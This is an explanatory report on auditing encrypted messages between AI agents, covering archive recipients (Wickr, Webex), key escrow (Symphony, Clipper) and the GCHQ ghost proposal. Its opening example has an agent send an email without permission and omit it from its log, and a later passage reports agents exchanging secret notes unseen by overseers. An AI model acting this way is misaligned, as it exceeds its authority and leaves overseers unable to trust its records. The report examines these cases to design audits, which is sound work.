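Suppose an agent needs permission for every email it sends. It sends three, but its log contains only two, each with a matching permission, so the log alone shows no violation. A mail gateway outside the company's control has a record of the third email, and a complete list of permissions contains none that covers it. Together, the gateway's record and the list show that the agent sent an email without permission. An auditor should also check the log for emails that the gateway never delivered.

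The comparison works because the gateway can identify each email and the agent that sent it. An MLS delivery service's records might show that Buyer received more messages than the retailer's log contains, but not the contents of the missing ones. An auditor would need another member's log to read those.

Overseers can also be slow to notice messages on their own systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that agents at OpenAI exchanged notes from May to July 2026, and that the company first described this publicly on 5 August.

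## Archive recipients in encrypted workplace messaging

An auditor who joins Buyer's group in epoch 6 cannot read a price the agents agreed on in epoch 4. Employers whose staff use encrypted chat have the same problem, because questions about a conversation often arise months later. Some employers therefore add a recipient that stores every message from the start.

### Record-keeping rules for brokers

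The law requires some employers to keep records. In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep the messages they send and receive about their business for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. The rule covers trades discussed on WhatsApp as well as by email.

In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages that its staff had sent by text, WhatsApp and personal email. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined JPMorgan companies another $75 million. Many other firms have settled similar cases. In January 2025, twelve firms agreed to pay the SEC a combined $63.1 million. Nine of them were investment advisers, which have their own record-keeping rules.

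The firms paid penalties for missing records, not for using encryption. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses this distinction to sell Wickr, its encrypted workplace messenger. AWS argues that a company can have both end-to-end encryption and an archive, and cites Rule 17a-4 as one reason to want both. It also says that Rule 3120 of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires firms to preserve messages, but that rule is about testing a firm's supervision of its staff.

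Rule 17a-4 covers messages according to what they are about, so a broker would struggle to argue that it could discard a message because an agent wrote it. The rule does not apply to Buyer because the retailer is not a broker.

### How Wickr copies messages to an archive

Wickr uses its own protocol instead of MLS. The sender's device encrypts each message with a new key, then shares that key with every recipient's device through a key exchange. An employer that wants an archive adds a retention process as one more recipient. When AWS announced the service, it described this process as "added to conversations, like a participant".

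At first, customers had to run this recipient, a program called the data retention bot, themselves. In July 2026, AWS (2026) announced a managed version. The two differ mainly in where the decryption happens, as a comparison by AWS shows:

| | Bot run by the customer | Managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Where messages become readable | Any machine the customer chooses | A sealed virtual machine on AWS's infrastructure |
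| How the archive stores them | As readable text, or encrypted if the customer supplies a key | Encrypted with a key in the customer's AWS account |
| Who keeps it running | The customer, without built-in alerts | AWS |

Suppose someone in the retailer's purchasing department writes to a colleague that 40 euros is acceptable. AWS's *Architecture Overview* describes the path of that message in the managed version:

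1. The employee's app sends the encrypted message to the colleague and automatically sends a copy to the bot's account.
2. Wickr's servers put the copy, still encrypted, into a queue.
3. The copy reaches a Nitro Enclave, AWS's name for the sealed virtual machine. The enclave uses the retailer's key to unlock the bot's private keys, and uses those to decrypt the message.
4. The enclave encrypts the message again under the retailer's key and writes it to the retailer's storage.

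To read an archived conversation, an administrator enters its identifier, a start date and an end date, according to AWS's *Access retained data*. The decrypted files appear in a second storage area, so each search creates another copy of the messages, which the retailer has to protect or delete. AWS's *Data retention data format* shows that the archive also records who created a room and who joined or left it, so an auditor can work out who could have read the message about 40 euros.

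### Who controls the keys

AWS states that Wickr "never accesses your messages and files". The enclave has no disk or network connection, and nobody can log in to it. Readable text exists only in its memory. The retailer can stop all decryption by disabling its key, and a log in the retailer's account lists every use of the key. According to AWS's *Security considerations*, Wickr's service can write to the retailer's archive but cannot read from it.

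All this depends on the program inside the enclave, which Wickr supplies and runs in an account it manages. In the same guide, AWS acknowledges "reasonable tradeoffs related to Wickr's end-to-end encryption", a qualification missing from the July announcement. Customers that do not accept those tradeoffs can run the bot on their own machines, but they must then maintain and secure it themselves.

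AWS offers a technical check on the program. When the enclave requests use of the retailer's key, it presents signed fingerprints of the software it is running. AWS's *Encryption at rest* says that only the verified Wickr program can decrypt sensitive data, but the access policy on the same page has an asterisk, which matches any value, for each of the three fingerprints. That policy requires the request to come from an enclave and through the role Wickr's service uses, but it doesn't restrict which program the enclave runs. The retailer could detect a different program afterwards from the fingerprints in its log. Elsewhere, AWS writes that only approved versions can decrypt and that the policy updates automatically with each release. That would be consistent with the printed policy only if AWS replaced the asterisks with specific fingerprints.

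The retailer's control over the key is a drawback for outside auditors because, as AWS warns, deleting the key makes every message in the archive permanently unreadable. A broker that deleted its key would break Rule 17a-4, but a company under investigation could still destroy the evidence.

### What users learn and what the archive misses

Retention is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, every client in the company's network receives a banner about it (AWS, *Configure serverless method*). With the older bot, users see the words "Data Retention Turned On" (AWS, *Bot-based data retention*). AWS compares the archive to a blind carbon copy in email, but this understates how much users are told, because the other recipients of an email do not learn about a blind copy.

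These notices go to the company's own network. AWS does not describe a notice to outsiders, such as a manufacturer's employee who writes to the retailer's staff. Its FAQ also gives conflicting answers on whether the archive includes what outsiders write. According to one, AWS does not record incoming content from other networks, and according to another, it retains conversations with external teams. The first answer may be out of date, since AWS (2023) extended retention to conversations with guests, external teams and partner networks.

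According to AWS, the archive bot captures messages sent after the company enables archiving. It cannot receive earlier messages because the senders' apps never made copies for it. Wickr limits new human members similarly. In Wickr RAM, a self-hosted version, people who join a room cannot decrypt messages sent before they joined, and ARMA Managed Services' *Where is the previous chat history in the room I just joined* calls this a fundamental security feature that nobody can change.

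Voice calls are another gap, because Wickr has no built-in way to record them. AWS has validated the older bot for about 11,000 messages an hour, and recommends that customers with more traffic look at other ways to scale it. Twenty agents that each sent a message every six seconds would exceed that rate, while a thousand employees would each have to send 11 messages an hour to reach it.

Wickr's senders can set messages to expire, or to disappear soon after the recipient has read them. These timers apply to the devices, but the archive keeps its copy. In an undated post, Wickr presents this as a way to leave little on phones for a thief to find while keeping a full record for the regulator. Chapman's draft for agents, by contrast, generally has recipients delete expired messages. Wickr also warns in the post that "data at rest is data at risk", which applies to the archive too. AWS's *Security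 considerations* notes that the bot brings together content that was previously only on individual devices, which gives the bot and its storage "exceptionally high security value".

A conversation with such a bot still counts as end-to-end encrypted only if the bot counts as one of the ends. In DesignRush's *Arvind Muthukrishnan on AWS Wickr’s Data Security-First Mindset*, Muthukrishnan argues that Wickr keeps its promise because the retention host "is encrypted too". Encryption on the host protects the stored messages from thieves, but an administrator still chose a reader for a conversation the employees started.

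### Webex messages and Webex meetings

Cisco's Webex uses the term "end-to-end encryption" for two different arrangements. For ordinary chat messages, a key management service holds the encryption keys. Webex says its cloud can use those keys for a limited set of tasks, including search, archiving and eDiscovery, the collection of electronic evidence for legal cases. Webex doesn't need an archive recipient because its service, which sits between the two endpoints, can decrypt the messages. Cisco's *Zero-Trust Security for Webex White Paper* nevertheless calls this "always-on end-to-end encryption for messaging".

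For meetings, Webex offers a stricter option that uses MLS and covers audio, video, chat, files and whiteboards. According to *Zero Trust Encryption*, a training guide for Webex, participants can save recordings of these meetings only to their own computers, because Webex does not have the keys it would need to offer cloud recording.

An employer that wants a record of a Webex meeting encrypted with MLS needs a participant to make one and hand it over. This is an endpoint log that depends on someone remembering to start it. MLS encryption is off unless the company or the host chooses it, so a company that must record its meetings centrally can use ordinary encryption instead and accept that Webex can decrypt them.

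### An archive member in an MLS group

Suppose the retailer adds a client called Archive to Buyer's group in epoch 1, before the bargaining starts. This requires no changes to MLS, and Archive can decrypt the offer in epoch 4 as Buyer can. Archive appears on the member list in Seller's and Shipper's clients, which gives the manufacturer notice of its presence. AWS does not describe such a notice for outsiders in Wickr.

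An MLS archive also depends less on the sender's software. In Wickr, each sender's app has to make a copy for the bot. In an MLS group, all members can compute the same message keys, so Archive can decrypt any group message it receives.

The main cost is to forward secrecy, because an archive exists to keep what the deleted message keys protected. In Wickr's managed service, each stored message has its own encryption key, but the customer's single master key unlocks all of them:

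```
MLS:      one message key   opens one message; the client then deletes the key
Archive:  one master key    opens every stored message while the archive exists
```

If a thief gains access to both Archive's storage and its master key after Archive has stored 50,000 messages, the thief can read all of them without any MLS keys. A thief who broke into Shipper instead would find only recent keys, if Shipper had deleted its old messages. A broker that must keep its records for three years cannot follow the advice of Beurdouche and colleagues to delete stored messages promptly.

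Wickr's managed service limits the damage from a compromised enclave by keeping the key that decrypts archived messages separate from the enclave that records them. An attacker who took over the enclave could read new messages as they arrived, but would still need access to the customer's account to read old ones, if the permissions work as AWS describes.

An archive member also complicates recovery after a theft of keys. It receives messages but never sends them, and Beurdouche and colleagues recommend requiring such clients to refresh their keys. Otherwise, when Buyer or Seller commits a change, its client encrypts the new secrets to Archive's old key. A thief who has that key can then keep reading the group's messages in each new epoch.

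A refresh also repairs only the group in which it happens. If Archive belongs to 200 of the retailer's groups and a thief copies all its keys, Archive has to refresh them separately in each group. Beurdouche and colleagues describe a way to extend some of the protection to another group, in which members export a secret from a repaired group and mix it into the other. The application then has to get that secret to members of the second group who do not have it.

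### Whether the archive is complete

Archive can appear on the member list without recording anything. Beurdouche and colleagues point out that a newly added client may never have received its Welcome message, or may have failed to decrypt it. The other members can be sure that it has joined only once it has verifiably contributed to the group's keys. A key refresh from Archive would therefore show the retailer that its client works, and would also limit the use of stolen keys.

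Archive can detect some of the messages that the delivery service withholds, because each sender's MLS messages carry a counter that the service cannot manipulate. If Archive receives Seller's messages 7 and 9, it can tell that number 8 is missing. The identifiers in Chapman's signed envelopes could not reveal this. But the counter restarts in each epoch, so if the missing message was Seller's last before a Commit, later numbers do not reveal the gap.

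If Archive crashes and loses its keys, it can rejoin as a new member, but it would have to get the messages it missed from a member that kept them. The retailer would then be relying on that member's honesty for that part of its archive.

A complete record of one group may still leave out part of a deal. Wickr applies retention to a company's whole network through one setting, whereas an MLS client has to join every group separately. Archive, like Buyer's own log, therefore misses the messages in any group that includes only Seller and Shipper.

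### Keeping the archive in the group

MLS lets any member remove any other, so an application that relies on an archive needs a rule to keep it in the group. Beurdouche and colleagues leave applications to decide when a member may add or remove others, which proposals a Commit may contain, and when members must commit a pending proposal. They do not discuss archives, but an application could use these policies to require the archive to be in the group.

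Such a rule is easier to apply inside one company than between two. Each company controls its own clients' policies, and the group splits if those policies conflict. The manufacturer would therefore have to agree to the rule and to the retailer's choice of who runs the archive.

Mahy's draft rules for chat rooms offer a way to state this agreement, since they include an option to require a named logging client. The July 2026 version from the IETF also has separate policies for message expiry, chat history and chat bots. According to an IETF draft from October 2024, each provider sets the range of policies it allows, and the person who creates a room chooses one within that range. A policy can prohibit self-deleting messages, for example, and users can examine it before or immediately on joining. A provider could presumably narrow its range to policies that require logging.

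These drafts are for chat services used by people. The closest counterpart among the agent systems is the collector in AGNTCY's demonstration, which stores performance data but not the agents' messages to each other.

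## Keys held by custodians: Symphony and the Clipper chip

A company that holds the only key to its message archive can destroy the evidence by deleting the key. Key escrow guards against this by leaving a copy of the key with a third party, who may release it under stated conditions. In 2015 several banks in New York accepted escrow for their encrypted chat. Two decades earlier, the US government had tried and failed to build escrow into telephones with the Clipper chip.

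### Symphony and New York's banking regulator

Symphony is a messaging service for financial firms. Fifteen large banks backed it before its launch on 15 September 2015, according to American Banker's *Will New York's Regulations for Symphony Take Hold*. Symphony promised in its marketing "Guaranteed Data Deletion" and encryption keys "known only by you, never by us".

Both promises worried the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS). In its July letter to the company, *Products Marketed by Symphony Communication Services* (2015), the department explained that regulators had found key evidence of rigged interest and exchange rates in chat transcripts the banks had kept. Some of the banks under investigation had since invested in Symphony. The department planned to ask each bank whether it would use the deletion feature, and whether the encryption could keep compliance staff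 or regulators from reviewing messages.

Four banks signed agreements with the department in September: Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon. The department described the terms in a statement the following month, when a fifth bank signed. The statement, which appears in Mondo Visione's *New York State Department of Financial Services Reaches Agreement With Société Générale* (2015), lists three duties:

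- The bank must have Symphony keep copies of all its messages for at least seven years.
- The bank must store a copy of the decryption keys with one or more custodians that it does not control.
- The bank must tell the department where those keys are.

The parties also agreed to discuss within five years whether new technology called for changes, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Banks reach accord with NY banking regulator* (2015) reports. The department told every other institution it regulates to sign a similar agreement before using Symphony.

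Suppose a trader at one of these banks discussed a benchmark rate in 2016, and the department began to investigate in 2020. If the bank had lost its keys or refused to use them, Symphony would still have the ciphertext and the custodian would still have the keys. The department could demand both and decrypt the messages. A department official told American Banker that the department could use a subpoena or its general power over regulated institutions. A thief would have to break into both Symphony and the custodian, since neither needs to hold the messages and the keys together.

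The department would not normally need the custodian. Each customer stored its own master key, according to Threatpost's *Sen. Warren Worried About Banks’ New Encrypted Messaging Platform*, and Symphony said its clients could decrypt and archive their messages and give them to regulators as before. The duplicate keys matter when a bank can't or won't cooperate.

Escrow suits Symphony because the "ends" of its end-to-end encryption are institutions. In *Contemporary digital communications*, a paper by the company, Folli, Renaudon and colleagues (2025) explain that a key manager under the customer's control computes a conversation's keys and distributes them to authorised participants, who do not agree on the keys among themselves. The bank can therefore supply keys to compliance staff from one place, without relying on each trader's device. A customer can also revoke access to its master key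 and so make the data unreadable to everyone. Folli and colleagues present this as an advantage, but the custodian's copy guards against the same loss of access.

American Banker found opinion divided. David Weiss, an analyst at Aite Group, said the rule would make criminal proceedings "so painful" because investigators could no longer go straight to the messaging company. Thomas Sporkin, a former enforcement official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, thought a custodian would assure regulators of getting the data they were entitled to. Weiss's complaint seems to be about the encryption more than the custodian, since without a custodian, investigators would have to rely on the participants. Symphony's *Secure and Compliant Communications* (2025) still directs authorities to the participants for the content of a conversation.

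### How the Clipper chip split its keys

In April 1993 the US government announced Clipper, a tamper-resistant chip that would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the authorities a way to decrypt them. AT&T had been planning to sell a telephone encryption device without such access. Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded the company to use Clipper instead and agreed to buy a significant number of the devices.

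The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) made the Clipper design a voluntary standard for unclassified government telephone communications. The institute and a division of the Treasury became the two escrow agents.

Each chip had its own device number and a secret device key. The system split the key into two components with an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. With four bits instead of the real 80:

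```
NIST's component         0110
Treasury's component     1101
device key               1011
```

Neither agent could learn anything about the device key from its own component, because every possible key remained equally likely.

The device key did not encrypt calls. The two telephones agreed on a fresh session key for each call, and each chip then sent a Law Enforcement Access Field alongside the encrypted conversation. The field contained 128 bits:

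```
session key, encrypted with the device key    80 bits
device number                                 32 bits
checksum                                      16 bits
```

The chip encrypted the whole field again with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. The device number told investigators which key to request. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), describe what happened next:

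1. Investigators with a lawful wiretap passed the call through a special processor, which used the family key to read the device number.
2. They sent the number to both escrow agents and certified their legal authority. A government attorney had to confirm that the wiretap was authorised.
3. Officers from each agency brought their component on a disk, and the processor combined the two into the device key.
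4. The processor used the device key to recover the session key for each call, and the session key to decrypt the call.
5. Investigators erased the device key by the end of the authorised period, and each escrow agent received confirmation.

The erasure was important because one device key could decrypt every call the chip ever encrypted, while a warrant might cover only 30 days.

### Why the government gave up

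In the public consultation on the standard, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals were concerned that the government had not announced the details of the escrow system, according to the 1994 notice in the Federal Register. NIST replied to critics that nobody outside government had to use the standard. But if use was voluntary, Blaze asks, why would criminals choose encryption that the government had said it could decrypt?

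The government had some leverage over manufacturers, who needed a special licence to export products with strong encryption. It offered easier terms for products with escrow. But Clipper required a dedicated chip just as software was making encryption almost free. AT&T's device cost more than $1,000, and no other company brought out a full product. In 1994 Blaze also found that the chip's safeguards could not guarantee the government's access. Blaze believes escrow would probably have failed even without this flaw, because of the cost and because a growing database of keys would have attracted thieves.

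*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) dates the end of the wider campaign for escrow to 2000 and attributes it to industry pressure during the dotcom boom and resistance from the European Union and others. By then the government had relaxed the export rules. NIST formally withdrew the Clipper standard on 19 October 2015, six days after New York's regulator told the institutions it regulates to put their Symphony keys in escrow.

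Investigators adapted to encryption. Of the 3,194 wiretaps in the latest annual report when Blaze wrote, six encountered encryption, and it did not prevent investigators from recovering evidence in any of them. Blaze's explanation is that the readable text, or the key to it, usually exists on some computer that investigators can reach. The figures predate the spread of end-to-end encryption in popular messaging apps, so they are weak evidence of how often it hinders investigators today. But the explanation applies to AI agents, because their deployers' software handles the text in readable form.

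### What escrow offers an auditor

Suppose the manufacturer goes bankrupt and somebody wipes the machine that ran Seller. The retailer has an encrypted archive of the negotiation, but its finance department suspects that the administrator who controls the key approved the odd price. An endpoint log or an archive member is no help if the suspect controls it. A custodian with a duplicate key could still open the archive if the encrypted messages survive.

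Escrow can also restrict who reads the record. An administrator with sole control of an archive can search it without anyone's agreement, but Clipper required two agencies to cooperate before investigators could decrypt anything. Denning and Smid describe a system that kept audit records throughout and barred the people who programmed the chips from acting as escrow agents or investigators. Escrow officers brought the key components to the processor but could not use it to decrypt calls. A company that wanted to reassure its business partners might find such a procedure easier to defend than an archive its own managers can open.

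Smid managed the programme and Denning reviewed it for the government. Their article states that it does not assess how well the safeguards would work. No escrow agent had released an operational key by the time they described the system in 1994. The audit records would also have been better evidence of who obtained a key than of what that person then listened to.

### Objections in *Keys Under Doormats*

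Abelson and fourteen other computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, wrote in July 2015, when leaders in the United States and Britain were calling for guaranteed government access to encrypted communications. They opposed a legal mandate for every product, but several of their objections concern escrow itself.

Abelson and colleagues start from a common suggestion. A message's key travels with the message, encrypted for the recipient, so the sender could encrypt the same key a second time for an escrow agent. The escrow agent's private key would then open every message ever sent this way, which forward secrecy is meant to prevent. They conclude that "all known methods of achieving third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy".

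A related objection is that modern encryption often uses one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so someone who gets the key from escrow could forge messages as well as read them. This objection is weaker for MLS, because each sender also signs its messages with a separate key. A custodian that held only message keys could read Seller's offer but could not sign a new one as Seller.

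The second general problem they identify is complexity. Every feature can interact with others and create a weakness, and a universal mandate would require hundreds of thousands of developers to add and test the access feature. Investigators would also use it in secret, which makes testing harder. When many of the same experts examined escrow in 1997, they found major flaws in all the openly proposed designs. The National Security Agency later tested telephone switches built for government wiretapping and found security problems in every switch submitted.

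Third, whoever holds the keys becomes a target. Engineers would normally protect the keys by storing them offline or dividing them among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues argue that demands for rapid access make this impractical. Clipper's interim system kept key components on disks that officers carried by hand. The planned final version was to let investigators decrypt calls within two hours of a valid request, so the escrow agents would store the components on workstations and send them electronically.

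Abelson and colleagues think jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle. They ask whether German and French organisations would use systems that gave the US government access to their data, and whether the United States and China could both accept the same custodian. New York avoided the problem by regulating only the institutions under its authority and letting each bank choose a custodian in consultation with the department. Even so, three of the five banks had their headquarters in Europe. If Buyer, Seller and Shipper worked for companies in three countries, a custodian for the whole group could receive conflicting orders from three courts.

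### Break-ins at interception systems

Abelson and colleagues support the third objection with cases from telephone networks. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown parties used the lawful-access function built into a Vodafone switch to tap the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

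In a larger intrusion, revealed in 2024, a suspected Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine US telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of leading politicians (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly announced that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement (CISA, 2024).

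The statement does not explain how they got that last set of data. According to TechTarget, The Wall Street Journal reported that the group may have gained and kept access to the systems that carriers use to comply with such requests. If so, a foreign intelligence operation also used systems built for US investigators. Those systems would not account for the whole intrusion, though. Gallagher describes a 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that had already found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's networks.

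In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps, and it later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. A security executive quoted by CPO Magazine said the attackers got in through an internet provider connected to the network. The FBI had not publicly identified them.

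None of these systems is known to have held escrowed keys, so the cases are only indirect evidence about custodians. They show that spies target systems that concentrate investigators' access, and that a government agency can fail to protect such a system of its own. They are the strongest evidence against systems that many agencies can use quickly and remotely. A thief who wanted one bank's Symphony messages would have to steal keys from a custodian and ciphertext from Symphony, which is harder than breaking into a single system that supplies both.

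### Why escrow fits MLS poorly

A Clipper chip kept the same device key for life, so the two escrow agents only had to store its components once. An MLS group has no such permanent key, because its secrets change with each epoch and its members delete message keys after use. Even a copy of every message key from one epoch would not decrypt messages from the next.

A custodian could therefore open an MLS group's messages only if somebody gave it one of two things:

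- *A continuing supply of secrets.* A member would have to send the custodian the encryption secret of every epoch, from which the message keys follow. A group that refreshed its keys every six hours would go through more than 10,000 epochs in the seven years that New York requires. If one delivery failed, the messages of that epoch would stay closed, and the gap might go unnoticed until an investigator needed them. Someone would also have to keep the ciphertext, as Symphony does for the banks.
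- *A stored copy of the messages.* A member could save the text under a key that does not change, and leave a duplicate of that key with the custodian. This is an archive with a spare key.

Both arrangements weaken forward secrecy, but they differ in how much a thief could read. The fixed key would open the entire archive, while an encryption secret stolen from the custodian would open only the messages of its own epoch, because nobody can compute the next epoch's keys from it.

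Symphony avoids these difficulties by having the customer's key manager compute the keys for each conversation. In MLS, the members compute the keys themselves so that they don't have to trust a central service to do it. The expired draft on associated parties would have shared some keys with a named outsider, but none that could decrypt messages. Nobody has applied either New York's arrangement or Clipper's to agents in MLS groups.

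### Escrow by choice and by law

Some proposed forms of escrow were milder than Clipper. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* covers one in which the escrow agents are commercial companies. The user's device registers with an escrow centre, which splits the private key among the agents and returns a certificate with the information needed to recover data. The user can change keys later. Like Clipper, this system limits access by dividing a key, but users or their employers choose one or more agents to hold it.

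Critics of escrow treat such private arrangements differently from a mandate. Abelson and colleagues point out that many corporations already escrow the keys to their employees' devices, and that the difficulty lies in scaling up a corporate mechanism to a global one. Applied to agents, the contrast looks like this:

| | A deployer's choice for its own agents | A mandate for all users |
|---|---|---|
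| Software that has to change | The deployer's | Every messaging product the law covers |
| What a stolen escrow key exposes | That deployer's conversations | Potentially the conversations of everyone whose keys it covers |
| Who decides on release | The deployer and its custodian, subject to the courts | Authorities in every country that demands access |
| Forward secrecy | Weaker in that deployer's groups | Weaker for everyone |

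The retailer could adopt escrow for Buyer without a redesign of MLS. This would still affect others, because Buyer's conversations include messages from Seller and Shipper. The manufacturer might delete its own copy after a week and never learn that a custodian could decrypt the retailer's copy for seven years. New York's agreements affected outsiders in the same way, because Symphony had to keep messages sent to the banks as well as those the banks sent.

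Voluntary escrow also does little to help a public authority investigate suspects who would never choose it. New York's rule fell between voluntary and mandatory escrow. The banks could pick their custodians and were free not to use Symphony, but any bank that used it had to put its keys in escrow. The department could enforce this because it already supervised the banks and knew which of them planned to use the service. A regulator of AI agents would first have to find out which companies' agents were in encrypted groups.

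## The ghost proposal and lawful access to group conversations

Key escrow requires a custodian to store keys before anyone suspects a crime. In November 2018, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested a method that avoids this. The company running an encrypted chat service would add investigators to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant, without telling the others. Opponents called this the "ghost" proposal.

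### What Levy and Robinson proposed

Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, represented both sides of GCHQ's work. Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the agency that helps to defend British networks, and Robinson was its technical director for cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes. They wrote about encrypted services with a mass market, and about access that a government authorises for a particular user's data and obtains with the provider's help. They set out six principles, here in shortened form:

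1. Privacy and security protections are critical to public confidence, so authorities should seek access only when they have a legitimate need, legal authorisation and no less intrusive option.
2. Investigators' methods have to change with technology.
3. Even with a legitimate need, investigators cannot expect complete access every time.
4. Targeted access should not give governments unfettered access to users' data.
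5. Access should not fundamentally change the trust between a provider and its users.
6. Transparency is essential.

The fourth principle rules out a key that opens everybody's messages. Levy and Robinson called global escrow under government control "a catastrophically dumb solution". They wanted an employee of the provider to carry out each request, which would limit the number of requests. They also argued against relying on hacking suspects' devices, because governments would then have to stockpile security flaws instead of reporting them so they can be fixed.

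The ghost proposal was their example of how the principles might work in practice. A provider usually controls the identity system and so decides which devices take part in a chat. It could silently add a police device. The messages would still be end-to-end encrypted, but the conversation would have "an extra 'end'".

Levy and Robinson compared the ghost with a telephone tap and thought it no more intrusive than the taps that elected representatives and judges already authorise. Investigators once attached crocodile clips to a line, and many early digital exchanges let them listen through the conference-call function. With a ghost, the provider would suppress a notification on the target's device, and possibly on the devices of people the target talks to, but Levy and Robinson wrote that "you don't even have to touch the encryption".

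A ghost does less damage than escrow in one respect. It receives messages only from the moment it joins, so it need not weaken forward secrecy, whereas a stolen escrow key may expose years of old conversations. The comparison with a telephone tap is weaker because an old telephone never showed its owner who was on the line, while an encrypted messaging app shows users who is in the conversation, and they rely on that information.

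### The open letter

Opponents replied in *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019). The 47 signatories were 23 civil society groups, 17 individual experts, and seven companies and trade associations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp (Franklin and Thompson, 2019, *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal*). They supported the six principles but thought the ghost would violate several of them.

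Their main objection concerned authentication. An app normally gets the recipient's public key from the provider's server. If the server supplies somebody else's key, the app encrypts the message so that person can read it instead.

Some apps therefore let users check the keys. Signal computes a "safety number" from the keys of the two people in a conversation, and WhatsApp has a similar code. Users can compare their numbers over the phone, and if the number later differs, they know that a key has changed. Apple's iMessage displays a notice when someone adds a device to an account. To hide a ghost, the provider would have to insert a key secretly and rewrite the app to mislead users about who was present.

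Levy and Robinson were right that the cipher could stay the same. But a cipher only limits reading to whoever holds certain keys, and users also need to know who holds them. Providers add participants to chats every day and do not normally conceal them, so the signatories seem to have the stronger argument about the fifth principle.

The two sides also disagreed about how many people the change would affect. Levy and Robinson expected the provider to suppress notices only for the target and perhaps the target's contacts. The signatories answered that every user relies on the same software, so every copy of the app would include the function for hiding a participant, and a mistake in it could expose everyone. Both claims can be true, since the provider might install the function for a billion people and activate it for only ten.

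The signatories also feared deliberate misuse. They cited a former police officer in the United States who discovered that 104 officers in 18 agencies had looked up her driving licence record 425 times. The record was in a state database rather than a messaging service, but the officers had authorised access to it. Levy and Robinson's human check would offer limited protection against such misuse, since they expected the provider to confirm that an authorisation existed without judging the details of the case. The signatories added that once the function existed, other governments could demand it.

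They also drew on a study in which a working group under President Obama examined access to encrypted devices. The group worried that people who feared remote access through software updates would turn updates off, leaving known flaws in their devices unfixed.

### A ghost in an MLS group

The architecture document for MLS discusses the same attack under the heading "Ghost Users and Impersonation". The protocol does not support adding a member without informing the rest. Its keys depend on the member list, so a client that calculated them without the ghost could no longer read new messages.

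Secrecy would therefore have to come from outside the protocol, in one of two places:

- *The identity system.* It could vouch that the investigators' key belongs to somebody already in the group, so that the ghost looks like another of Seller's clients.
- *The client software.* It could process the new member correctly but leave it off the list that it displays or records.

Both approaches would make users who are not under investigation less secure. Beurdouche and colleagues write that members can rely on the membership list if the other members and the authentication service are honest. Once that service certifies one false key, nobody who depends on it can be sure that any other key is genuine, and a thief who broke into the service could create ghosts too. Client software that can hide a member for the police can also hide one for anyone who gains control of that function.

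Key transparency is a public log of the keys issued under each name. It makes a false identity easier to catch because other people's clients accept a key only if it appears in the log. A provider that wanted to add a ghost as Seller would have to log the extra key, where the manufacturer could see it, or leave it out, in which case Buyer's client would reject it. The service might still show different users different versions of the log, so users need a way to confirm that they are all seeing the same one. Key transparency does not stop the service from issuing a false key, and it does not help if the client hides what it finds.

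Beurdouche and colleagues describe another warning sign. A person's devices often belong to all the same groups, so a "device" that appears in only one of them is suspicious. But devices do not join every group at the same moment, so a brief mismatch may be innocent.

The proposal assumes a service like WhatsApp, where one company runs the servers, distributes the keys and writes the app. Companies that use agents may divide those jobs. If the retailer issues Buyer's certificate and maintains its client, and the manufacturer does the same for Seller, the network operator controls neither the certificates nor the clients, the two places where a ghost could be hidden. A deployer's software can also compare the member list with the one it expects and raise an alarm if the two differ.

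Other arrangements give the operator more control. HOL advertises a broker that derives an identity for each agent, and such a broker might be able to vouch for a false one. A company that runs SLIM's Channel Manager already holds the group's secrets, so investigators who could compel its help would not need a ghost. Nobody has published a version of the GCHQ proposal for AI agents in MLS groups.

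### Capability notices in the United Kingdom

Under section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. The notice obliges the company to be able to help with warrants, which can mean building or keeping a means of access. It does not itself authorise anyone to read a message.

Under *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, a notice may require a company to begin interception within one working day of receiving a warrant, and to tell the government in advance about new services or changes to existing ones. It may require the company to be able to intercept the communications of one in 10,000 of its British users at the same time. It may also require the company to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of" the company, where that is reasonably practicable.

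None of these obligations mentions adding a hidden participant. How far they apply to an MLS group would depend on who encrypted the messages. If the retailer's own software encrypts Buyer's messages, a network operator could argue that the encryption is not the operator's. A company such as Skytale, which supplies both the relay and the encryption software, would have more difficulty arguing this. It could still argue that removing the encryption is not reasonably practicable, because its relay has no keys.

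The law would treat messages between agents as communications, because section 261 of the Act, *Telecommunications definitions*, covers signals "between persons, between a person and a thing or between things". Telecommunications operators include anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, even from abroad, or who controls a system in the UK for transmitting communications. The retailer might qualify if it ran its own messaging servers.

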